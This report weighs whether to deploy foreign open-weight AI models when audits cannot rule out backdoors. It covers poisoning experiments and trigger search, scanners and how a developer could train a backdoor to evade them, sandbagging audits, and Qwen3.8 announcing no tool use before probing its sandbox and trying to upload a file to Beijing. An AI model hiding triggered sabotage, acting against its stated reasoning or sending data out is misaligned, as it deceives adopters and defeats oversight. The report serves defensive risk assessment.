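# Deciding whether to deploy foreign open-weight AI models when security audits cannot rule out sabotage

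## Open weights, hidden behavior and the adopter's problem

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights, and once it ends they determine how the model responds to any input. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese AI (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Few developers also release the training data and code, so people who download an open-weight model usually don't get its provenance, the documented history of who made it, how, and from what data.

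The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A company or agency in another country can download one, test it for months, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether it contains harmful behavior that appears only under a condition the testers never tried. The adopter then has to decide whether to use the model anyway, for which work, and with what protections. Most of the public argument concerns Chinese models and American adopters, but an Indian ministry considering an American model is in much the same position.

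### Where the model runs, and how many people run one

Anyone who uses a developer's app or API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) sends every prompt to the developer's computers. An adopter that self-hosts keeps both the weights and its prompts on computers it controls. An American cloud company may also run a Chinese model for its customers, who then trust the cloud company with their data and the Chinese developer only for the weights. Adopters can also train a downloaded model further, which produces a derivative that may inherit the faults of the original weights.

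*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, an October 2026 post by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, describes the appeal of self-hosting. Using a closed API means sending sensitive data to someone else's cloud and taking the vendor's word on safety, while downloading the weights seems to remove any need to trust the provider.

Nobody has a full count of how many adopters use Chinese open models, because anyone with enough hardware can run one without telling anybody. Partial counts suggest that many do. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers with 15.8 percent. Cohere, citing Hugging Face's own report, puts the Chinese share at 41 percent for the year before March 2026. The two counts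 may use different methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Chinese models also handled more than 30 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, gives the most dramatic figures for the spread of Chinese models. Their share of global AI workloads rose from one percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen family has been downloaded over 700 million times. The workload figures are unreliable because no one can observe all workloads. The figures for derivatives may matter more in the long run. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, and Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, puts the more recent share at 70 percent.

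### Four risks that people run together

People who object to Chinese models usually have one of four things in mind.

The simplest risk is that users send their data abroad. Each call to a developer's API includes the user's question, background material and often the earlier conversation. According to Fedasiuk, a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words. A startup that builds its internal coding assistant on DeepSeek's API sends pieces of its own code to servers in China throughout the day.

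Ordinary security flaws are mistakes and weak safeguards that nobody planted. A model may write buggy code, obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or give in too easily to harmful requests, as official US tests of DeepSeek found. The downloaded files can also be dangerous themselves. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Fedasiuk cites this count as a sign that backdoors are already a fact of life, but it is weak evidence because suspicious files, which anyone can upload and a scanner can flag, are a separate problem from hidden behavior in the weights.

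Chinese regulations require models to suppress output that the government considers a threat to "social stability". This political censorship is also in the weights, but it's fairly easy to detect, for example by asking the model about Taiwan. It matters more for a tool that summarizes the news than for one that sorts invoices.

Planted sabotage means someone deliberately trained harmful behavior into the model and hid it. The model might leak data, write code with a security flaw that the attacker knows about, or fail at a chosen moment.

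Self-hosting stops the routine flow of data to the developer's servers, but it doesn't address flaws, censorship or sabotage, because these are in the weights. Data can also still leak when adopters run models as agents, as many now do. Agents execute commands and use the internet on their own, so one with an open network connection can send data out.

The categories can be hard to tell apart, as Luria's study of Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba model for writing software, shows. The model was 19 percent more likely to produce an app an attacker could hack when the customer was a US defense contractor instead of a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. This looks like sabotage because the customer's identity triggers worse behavior. The results don't show that anyone planned it, though the risk to the contractor is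 the same either way. A model that has learned to treat certain groups as hostile might do worse work for them as a side effect. Luria reports that the gaps closed after his company, Hirundo, removed the model's political alignment. That is consistent with a side effect but doesn't rule out a plan, and Hirundo has a commercial interest in promoting its fix.

### Triggers, backdoors and audits

A backdoor is behavior that someone deliberately builds into a model and that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, activates it. The trigger can be a string of odd characters that the attacker later places on a web page for the model to read, or something that appears in the victim's own work. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing "anthropic", the name of an American AI company, as the trigger. A model with that trigger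 would behave normally for almost everyone and misbehave on the intended target's computers.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance. Even if the trigger is just four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sequences.

An audit is any organized search for hidden or unsafe behavior. Auditors have several methods, and most audits combine a few:

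- Benchmark testing measures how well the model performs standard tasks.
- Red-teaming sets people, or other models, to provoke bad behavior.
- Trigger search varies the input systematically in the hope of setting off a backdoor.
- Interpretability work examines the activity inside the network for signs of a hidden rule.
- File scanning checks the download for malicious code and leaves the weights' behavior alone.
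- A provenance review goes through the training data and records, if the developer hands them over.

A clean audit result means that nobody found a backdoor, but one may still exist. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote that when the training data is closed, open weights alone aren't enough to conclusively rule out that a model would slip backdoors into the code it writes.

### What 250 documents can do

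The best-known evidence that planting a backdoor is feasible comes from a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning, in which an attacker with no access to the developer's computers puts text on the public web, where developers collect training data. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model that is an impractical amount of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew.

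The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more data, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and ended with several hundred random tokens. A model can learn from such documents that gibberish follows the trigger. The team also tried some variations in the amount of data and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

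The researchers scored the attack by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable a text is from one token to the next. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while output without the trigger stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training data.

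Gibberish is a harmless payload, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure. Smaller experiments with other behaviors also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present.

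The result has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic's own summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as inserting flaws into code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

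Some of that gap has since closed. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in small agent models during the first stage of training. It survived clean post-training, and the models issued an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Ordinary capability tests did not detect it. The main experiments used far more poison than the 250 documents contained, at 0.1 percent of the data, or roughly 100 million tokens. But the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command some of the time with only about 500,000 tokens of poison, close to the amount in those documents.

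All of this concerns outsiders, who have to sneak their text past the developer. The developer itself chooses the training documents, writes the post-training examples and decides what to reward, so it can train a backdoor in directly, check that it works, and check that the usual tests miss it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) classifies published attacks partly by whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data for it. The figure of 250 is therefore irrelevant when the developer is hostile, though it still matters that models readily learn hidden rules. The figure does matter when the developer is honest, because an outsider could poison its model, in China or in the United States.

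### China's National Intelligence Law

Any developer could plant a backdoor, but suspicion falls on Chinese developers in particular largely because of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which, as Fedasiuk quotes it, companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". A Chinese AI company would have a legal duty to help if the security services asked, and its foreign users might never hear about it.

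The argument from Chinese law is much stronger for data access than for sabotage. If a user's contracts and source code already sit on a server in China, the company holds them and the state needs only to ask. Sabotage would require officials to want a backdoor in a particular model and ask for it before release. Engineers would have to build one that works, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet while thousands of foreign researchers examined the model. The company would also be risking its whole foreign business. The law affects only whether the company could refuse. It isn't evidence that anyone made a request or that any given model contains a backdoor. Because it applies equally to every Chinese developer, it can't help an adopter tell a sabotaged model from a clean one, but it does give a reason to start with more suspicion.

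### No proven case, and one strange one

As of mid-November 2026, nobody had publicly shown a deliberate state backdoor in a major open-weight model. The closest thing to a case came from Cohere that October.

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that Cohere ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview model Alibaba had released in August. The test used a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job, and the task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, blocked the connection. When Cohere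 ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

The destination and the mismatch between reasoning and action made people think of espionage, but training could also explain the behavior. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Researchers quickly came to favor an explanation of this kind, according to *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Cohere said that it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang added that Cohere's own models had developed odd habits in training.

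Cohere also looked for a trigger by giving the model the opening of the model's own upload command and sampling hundreds of continuations. In an alarming 23 to 36 percent of them, the model targeted the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior, and they have a point, because the percentage measures what the model does once a suspicious command is under way and is little evidence of how often it starts one.

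The security company Check Point then replayed the incident 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the upload destinations varied, which fits a confused habit somewhat better than a fixed collection point. Wes concluded on November 12 that no data had been shown to get out and that the backdoor remained unproven.

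Whether or not it was an accident, the behavior was very hard to catch. According to Constantin's account of Cohere's tests, it appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, a deployment with 10 million turns a week might encounter it up to 100 times a week, while an auditor who ran 10,000 prompts would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it at all.

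## What a clean audit changes: a worked calculation

A hypothetical payment software company wants a coding model for its programmers. Running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines would cost $400,000 a year less than the closed American model it uses now. The company hires auditors, who spend two months examining the Chinese model and find no backdoor. All figures in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for a real model.

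The value of the clean result depends on three probabilities. The prior, p, is the probability that the company gave to a backdoor before the audit, here 5 percent. Detection power, d, is the probability that the audit would find a backdoor if there were one. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the auditors would report a backdoor in a model that has none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of a backdoor after a clean result:

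p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a backdoor and 950 don't. An audit with d = 60 percent and no false alarms catches 30 of the 50 and passes the other 20, along with all 950 clean models. So 970 models pass, and 20 of those, or 2.1 percent, have a backdoor.

A weaker audit, with d = 10 percent, would lower the probability of sabotage only slightly, from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. With d = 90 percent, it would fall to 0.5 percent. To get it below 1 percent, the company needs a detection power of about 81 percent.

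### False alarms

Equivalently, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by (1 − d)/(1 − f). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a similar ratio to measure how much any safety test can establish. If a red team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones, the ratio is 1, and the team's failure to break a particular model is no evidence either way.

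Setting f to zero therefore makes the audit look more informative than it is. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested how well people could find sabotage in records of AI research projects. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged projects, but also 17 of 49 honest ones. These rates come from research records, so they don't carry over to audits of model weights, but they can illustrate the effect of false alarms. If the company's auditors had the same rates, a clean result would lower the probability of sabotage from 5 percent to 3.5 percent. With the same detection rate and no false alarms, it would lower the probability to 2.3 percent. A warning from auditors with those false alarms would raise it only from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

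An auditor who finds a working trigger is in a better position, because anyone can type it in and watch the model misbehave. If the company counts only findings like this, f is probably close to zero, but d is lower because auditors will sometimes suspect a real backdoor that they can't demonstrate.

### Ten thousand clean samples and one secret string

Much of an audit consists of running the model many times and checking its output. Suppose the auditors give it 10,000 coding tasks and find no sabotage. If the model sabotages a fraction r of such tasks, the chance of seeing none in n tries is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n (the rule of three). With 95 percent confidence, the model sabotages at most 0.03 percent of tasks like these.

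If the company's programmers send a million requests a year (again an illustrative figure), a sabotage rate of 0.03 percent would still mean 300 sabotaged answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean samples.

Kaur calculates how quickly the evidence from a clean test weakens as misbehavior becomes rarer. The calculation compares a model that misbehaves at some rate with one that misbehaves half as often, using a test of 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1 percent, a run with no misbehavior shifts the odds toward the safer model about 14-fold. At 0.1 percent it shifts them 1.3-fold, and at 0.001 percent by about a quarter of one percent. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run can double the odds in favor of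 the safer model only if the higher rate is above roughly 1.4 in 100,000. The upload attempts that Cohere caught in Qwen3.8 were rarer than that.

All of these bounds also assume that the test inputs resemble the ones that matter. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that interpreting a count of zero failures requires knowing how the testers sampled, what behavior they were looking for and what error they would tolerate. Testing a model on ten thousand ordinary coding tasks bounds its failure rate only on tasks of that kind, and an attacker chooses a trigger that doesn't occur in them.

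Suppose the trigger is a secret string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10<sup>15</sup> such strings. Auditors who tried 10,000 of them at random would have one chance in 100 billion of finding the trigger, and at 1,000 tries a second they would need about 32,000 years to try them all. The sampling's detection power for this backdoor is practically zero, so the company's estimate stays at 5 percent. Testing the model on ten million ordinary tasks wouldn't help, because a backdoored model and a clean one would both pass them.

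Real triggers can be easier to find than that, because models often respond to a rough version of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors with a five-token trigger and then tried random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more tokens. If any one of the three secret tokens were enough, the auditors could test the whole vocabulary in under two minutes at the same speed.

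So the way to raise d is to search more cleverly. Kaur calculates that, for a harm with a rate of one in a thousand, one attack campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones is worth about 4,400 prompts of passive testing.

### Published detection rates

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest what d might be. In each, researchers planted hidden behavior in models and counted how often auditors found it.

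Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft report the most encouraging numbers. Their scanner needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 sampling settings. The output often reproduces training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and checks each for signs of a trigger, such as whether the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt or whether its answers become unusually uniform. It then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to see if the model's behavior changes.

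The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that printed a fixed sentence when triggered, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. If its detection rate were 88 percent, as it was for the fixed sentence, a clean scan would lower the company's 5 percent estimate to 0.6 percent. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same.

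Other experiments found lower rates. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the auditor already knows which bad behavior to look for. The simplest method was to try about 24,000 random tokens and rank them by how often each produced the behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test configurations. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates, so this result measures whether an auditor would recognize the trigger, and real auditors have to find it first. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

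*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied 56 models with hidden habits, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, that were trained not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the habit in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. The agent was allowed ten guesses per attempt and knew there was something to find, while the company's auditors don't know whether there is. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger investigator might do better.

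The worst results came from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which auditors faced a live opponent. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two secretly underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits designed to look suspicious. A blue team of auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and judged only one correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and one saboteur, and cleared the other saboteur. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it judged two correctly. A company choosing among these five models would have done better to ignore the blue team's verdicts, though Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to derive detection rates from so few models.

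For the calculation, then, anything from 10 to 90 percent is a defensible value of d, depending on the backdoor and the method.

### Why a state's backdoor may be harder to find

All these rates are for backdoors that researchers planted, usually by training a finished model further on a few thousand examples. In a companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues call such cheap methods unrealistic. Their own backdoors often left traces. Scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10 points, and some models became easy to jailbreak with many different strings. A developer with a large budget could notice such traces and train them away before release.

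The test backdoors were also simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open ones, and looked mainly for fixed trigger phrases. The last step of their scanner can recognize only behavior that someone has written a score for, and they wrote scores only for repetitive output and insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a trigger with two parts, such as signs of an American codebase plus the name of a particular company. A backdoor with that kind of trigger would stay inactive in nearly any test lab.

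A developer could rebuild Microsoft's scanner from the paper, run it on its own backdoored model, and keep training until the model passes. The scanner's detection power might be close to zero against that developer, whatever it was in the experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore near misses of its trigger, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a defense, "rather than a silver bullet". *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. But Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data can't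 get this protection.

In practice, hiding a backdoor can weaken it, at least for attackers with modest means. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then searches for other prompts on which the two still differ. Because the harmless prompts don't include the trigger, the trusted model never learns the hidden rule. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to resemble the trusted one. This attacker couldn't suppress the difference between the models without weakening the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues got mixed results when they trained backdoors to leave the model's ordinary activity unchanged. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative mostly survived this training, while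 those that switched off its refusals mostly failed.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on four backdoors they had built. It was worst at ranking the relevant prompts when the trigger combined two conditions, a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position. A spy agency would probably want a similar trigger.

An adopter can combine audits. Two independent audits with d = 60 percent would together catch 84 percent of backdoors and lower the company's estimated chance of a backdoor to 0.8 percent. But two scanners that both depend on memorized training examples aren't independent, because both will miss a backdoor that leaves none. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization when they tried the Microsoft method on one of their own backdoors. Combining methods that look for different things helps more, as does including tests that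 the auditors have never published.

### From a probability to a decision

Whether 2.1 percent is acceptable depends on what the company could lose. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) says of AI agents in general that a spotless record bounds the risk only when combined with a model of the losses from failures. The simplest such model multiplies together the probability of a backdoor after the audit, the chance that someone activates it in a given year, and the loss if that happens.

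Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of activation is 5 percent a year and the loss would be $50 million. The expected loss is then about $50,000 a year, well under the $400,000 saving, so the company should deploy the model. If the model writes code that handles customers' money and the loss could reach $1 billion, the expected loss is about $1 million a year, so the company should stay with its current supplier. The two options break even at a loss of about $390 million.

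The same arithmetic shows what the audit was worth. With $50 million at stake, the company would have deployed the model without an audit, because the expected loss is only $125,000 (5 percent × 5 percent × $50 million). The audit was still worth about $63,000 in the first year, because it had a 3 percent chance of finding a backdoor and stopping the deployment. With $1 billion at stake, the same audit (d = 60 percent) is worth nothing, because the company would reject the model both without an audit and after a clean result. It should pay only for an audit with a detection power above about 85 percent, since a clean result from a weaker audit would not change its decision.

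Restricting what the model can do and reach lowers the third number instead, and may well be cheaper than a better audit.

The chance of activation is the least certain of the three numbers because it depends on someone's choice. A government with a good backdoor might save it for a crisis, since using it could expose it. Years without an incident are therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if the 5 percent is right and the company would notice an attack, ten years without one would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 2.1 to about 1.2 percent.

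### A prior that nobody agrees on

The 5 percent prior is invented, and no one has a good way to replace it with a measured figure. The table shows how much the result depends on the prior. All numbers are illustrative, and f = 0 throughout.

| Prior | After a clean audit, d = 10% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
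| 20% | 18.4% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

Someone who starts with a 20 percent estimate that the model is sabotaged and gets a clean result from an excellent audit ends up more worried than someone who starts at 1 percent and does no audit.

The lack of any proven state backdoor is some evidence for a low prior, but how strong that evidence is also depends on d, the audits' detection power. Suppose auditors had examined 20 major models with a detection power of 60 percent and found nothing. At 95 percent confidence, up to 23 percent of such models could still have a backdoor. With a detection power of 10 percent, the same record would be compatible with a backdoor in every one of them.

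The company also has to decide whether its prior includes backdoors planted by outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 later trained on that text, which let users get around the model's safeguards. Including such backdoors raises the prior for Chinese and American models alike.

The company's managers don't have to agree on a prior, as long as their priors are on the same side of the break-even point. With d = 60 percent and $50 million at stake, anyone whose prior is below about 32 percent should favor deployment, and that probably includes most people who worry about Chinese models. With $1 billion at stake, only those below about 2 percent should. A manager who says 1 percent and one who says 10 percent therefore need to resolve their disagreement only when $1 billion is at stake.

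A prior of zero or 100 percent is useless because no evidence can change it. An official who is certain that every Chinese model contains a backdoor, for example, has no reason to order an audit.

### Losses that everyone shares

The calculation so far considers one company alone. Suppose 1,000 companies are in the same position, each with $50 million at risk. If they all use different models with unrelated backdoors, about one company is hit in a typical year, and its $50 million loss is painful but ordinary. If they all use the same model and the attacker strikes them together, there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that all of them are hit at once and lose $50 billion in total. The expected annual loss is $50,000 per company either way.

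The second situation is much worse, for reasons the average doesn't reflect. Insurers can cover one victim a year but not a thousand on the same day. Firms that clean up after attacks would run out of staff. A company's bank and suppliers might also be down, so its loss would probably exceed $50 million.

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a scenario of this kind, set in 2028. Chinese operatives poison the training data of a leading American coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to software whenever it detects an American environment. They keep the flaws rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes in AI-written code. Nobody finds out for nine months, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe, so companies and agencies rewrite years' worth of it. The scenario is fictional and involves a closed American model, but the mechanism would be the same for a popular open-weight model.

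No single adopter has much reason to count these losses. The payment company saves $400,000 by using the same model as many others, while most of the extra danger falls on others. It also can't lose more than it owns, and its customers bear the rest. This is a reason for a government or industry body to run the calculation for all adopters together and consider how many of them depend on one model.

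### Expected value or precaution

A company using expected-value reasoning multiplies each possible loss by its probability and picks the option with the better total. If it follows a precautionary rule instead, it refuses any model that might do catastrophic damage, however unlikely that seems, until someone has shown that the model is safe.

The case for precaution is strongest when the probabilities are guesses, as they are here. The company's answer rests on a prior without data, a detection power measured on other people's backdoors, and an activation rate that a foreign government controls. Small changes to these guesses can reverse the answer. Suppose the managers think there's a 90 percent chance that the loss would be $50 million and a 10 percent chance that it would be $5 billion because the flawed code has spread to their customers. The expected loss rises from about $50,000 to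 about $560,000 a year, and the model is no longer worth using. Averages also mislead when a loss would bankrupt the company. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million, but a company with $300 million in the bank would either lose nothing or go under.

Precaution forbids too much. Fedasiuk writes that no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor in even a mid-sized model. A rule that demands proof of safety would therefore exclude every powerful model that the adopter didn't train itself, including the closed American one the company already uses. It would also ignore the cost of saying no, which is $400,000 a year here and could be much more for a hospital or a small country with no affordable alternative. An expected-value calculation at least makes people write down their assumptions, so others can challenge them. Fedasiuk wants to raise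 the cost of poisoning models and to have some accountability when an attack succeeds, since a perfectly secure supply chain isn't achievable.

Kaur draws a comparison with medicine. Regulators once took the absence of side effects in small drug trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators responded by requiring trials large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make, rather than by banning new drugs.

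For most adopters, the right approach depends on the worst plausible loss. If the company could survive that loss, and thousands of others wouldn't suffer it at the same moment, expected value is the better guide, and rough numbers are enough. If the loss could destroy the company or spread far beyond it, a clean audit shouldn't settle the matter, whether its detection power is 60 percent or 90. The company should either refuse the model or change the deployment until the worst case is tolerable. This approach puts less weight on the prior and more on an honest estimate of the worst case. That estimate is especially hard to make for a coding model, because the code it writes stays in use after the company has switched the model off.

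## What tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen found and left open

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess, among other things, "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from rival countries' AI. That could include searching for backdoors. CAISI's published evaluations measure how capable the models are, how easily outsiders can misuse them and, in some cases, how closely they follow the Chinese government's positions.

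### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results from 19 benchmarks, some private. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's API, so the results apply to adopters who self-host.

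For a company that uses agents, the most worrying result is how easily DeepSeek-based agents were hijacked. In an agent hijacking attack, as CAISI defines it, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a code repository. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the original R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

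The gap on jailbreaks was just as wide. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This matters a lot for a public chatbot but much less for a tool that only a company's own programmers use, because they have little reason to attack it.

NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The absolute rates were low. According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

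Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An agent that hands over login codes is dangerous whoever made it, but the result is not evidence that DeepSeek intended harm. A state planning sabotage would also prefer a weakness that only it could exploit to one that any criminal could use.

### Later evaluations

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The published results cover capabilities and censorship. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese government talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and that it was even less censored in Spanish and Arabic. These figures aren't comparable with the DeepSeek ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. Someone who tested the model only in English would have concluded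 that it was hardly censored. The language of the question works a bit like a secret trigger, though it isn't one, because the behavior mostly doesn't appear until a tester tries the right condition.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered only capability and cost. By DeepSeek's own benchmark results, the model was about as good as American models from two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, using benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of which weren't public. A model can look better on tests that its developer picked, presumably including security tests.

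CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) returned to security. Z.ai is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. In CAISI's hijacking test, the model worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. For each malicious task and each route into the office, the testers chose whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on a practice set, then used it on new cases. None of these chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

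CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one route, in five runs, so it is weaker evidence than the first. Still, the result is very different from the DeepSeek findings of nine months earlier. An adopter who ruled out GLM-5.2 because R1 was easy to hijack would be relying on results for another company's older model.

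CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. CAISI also points out that anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

The setup of these security tests favored the American models. CAISI ran the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on and the Chinese models with no added filters, as a self-hosting adopter would get them. This is a fair comparison of what an adopter receives but not of the weights, because an adopter could add its own filters.

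### Kimi K3 and the British institute

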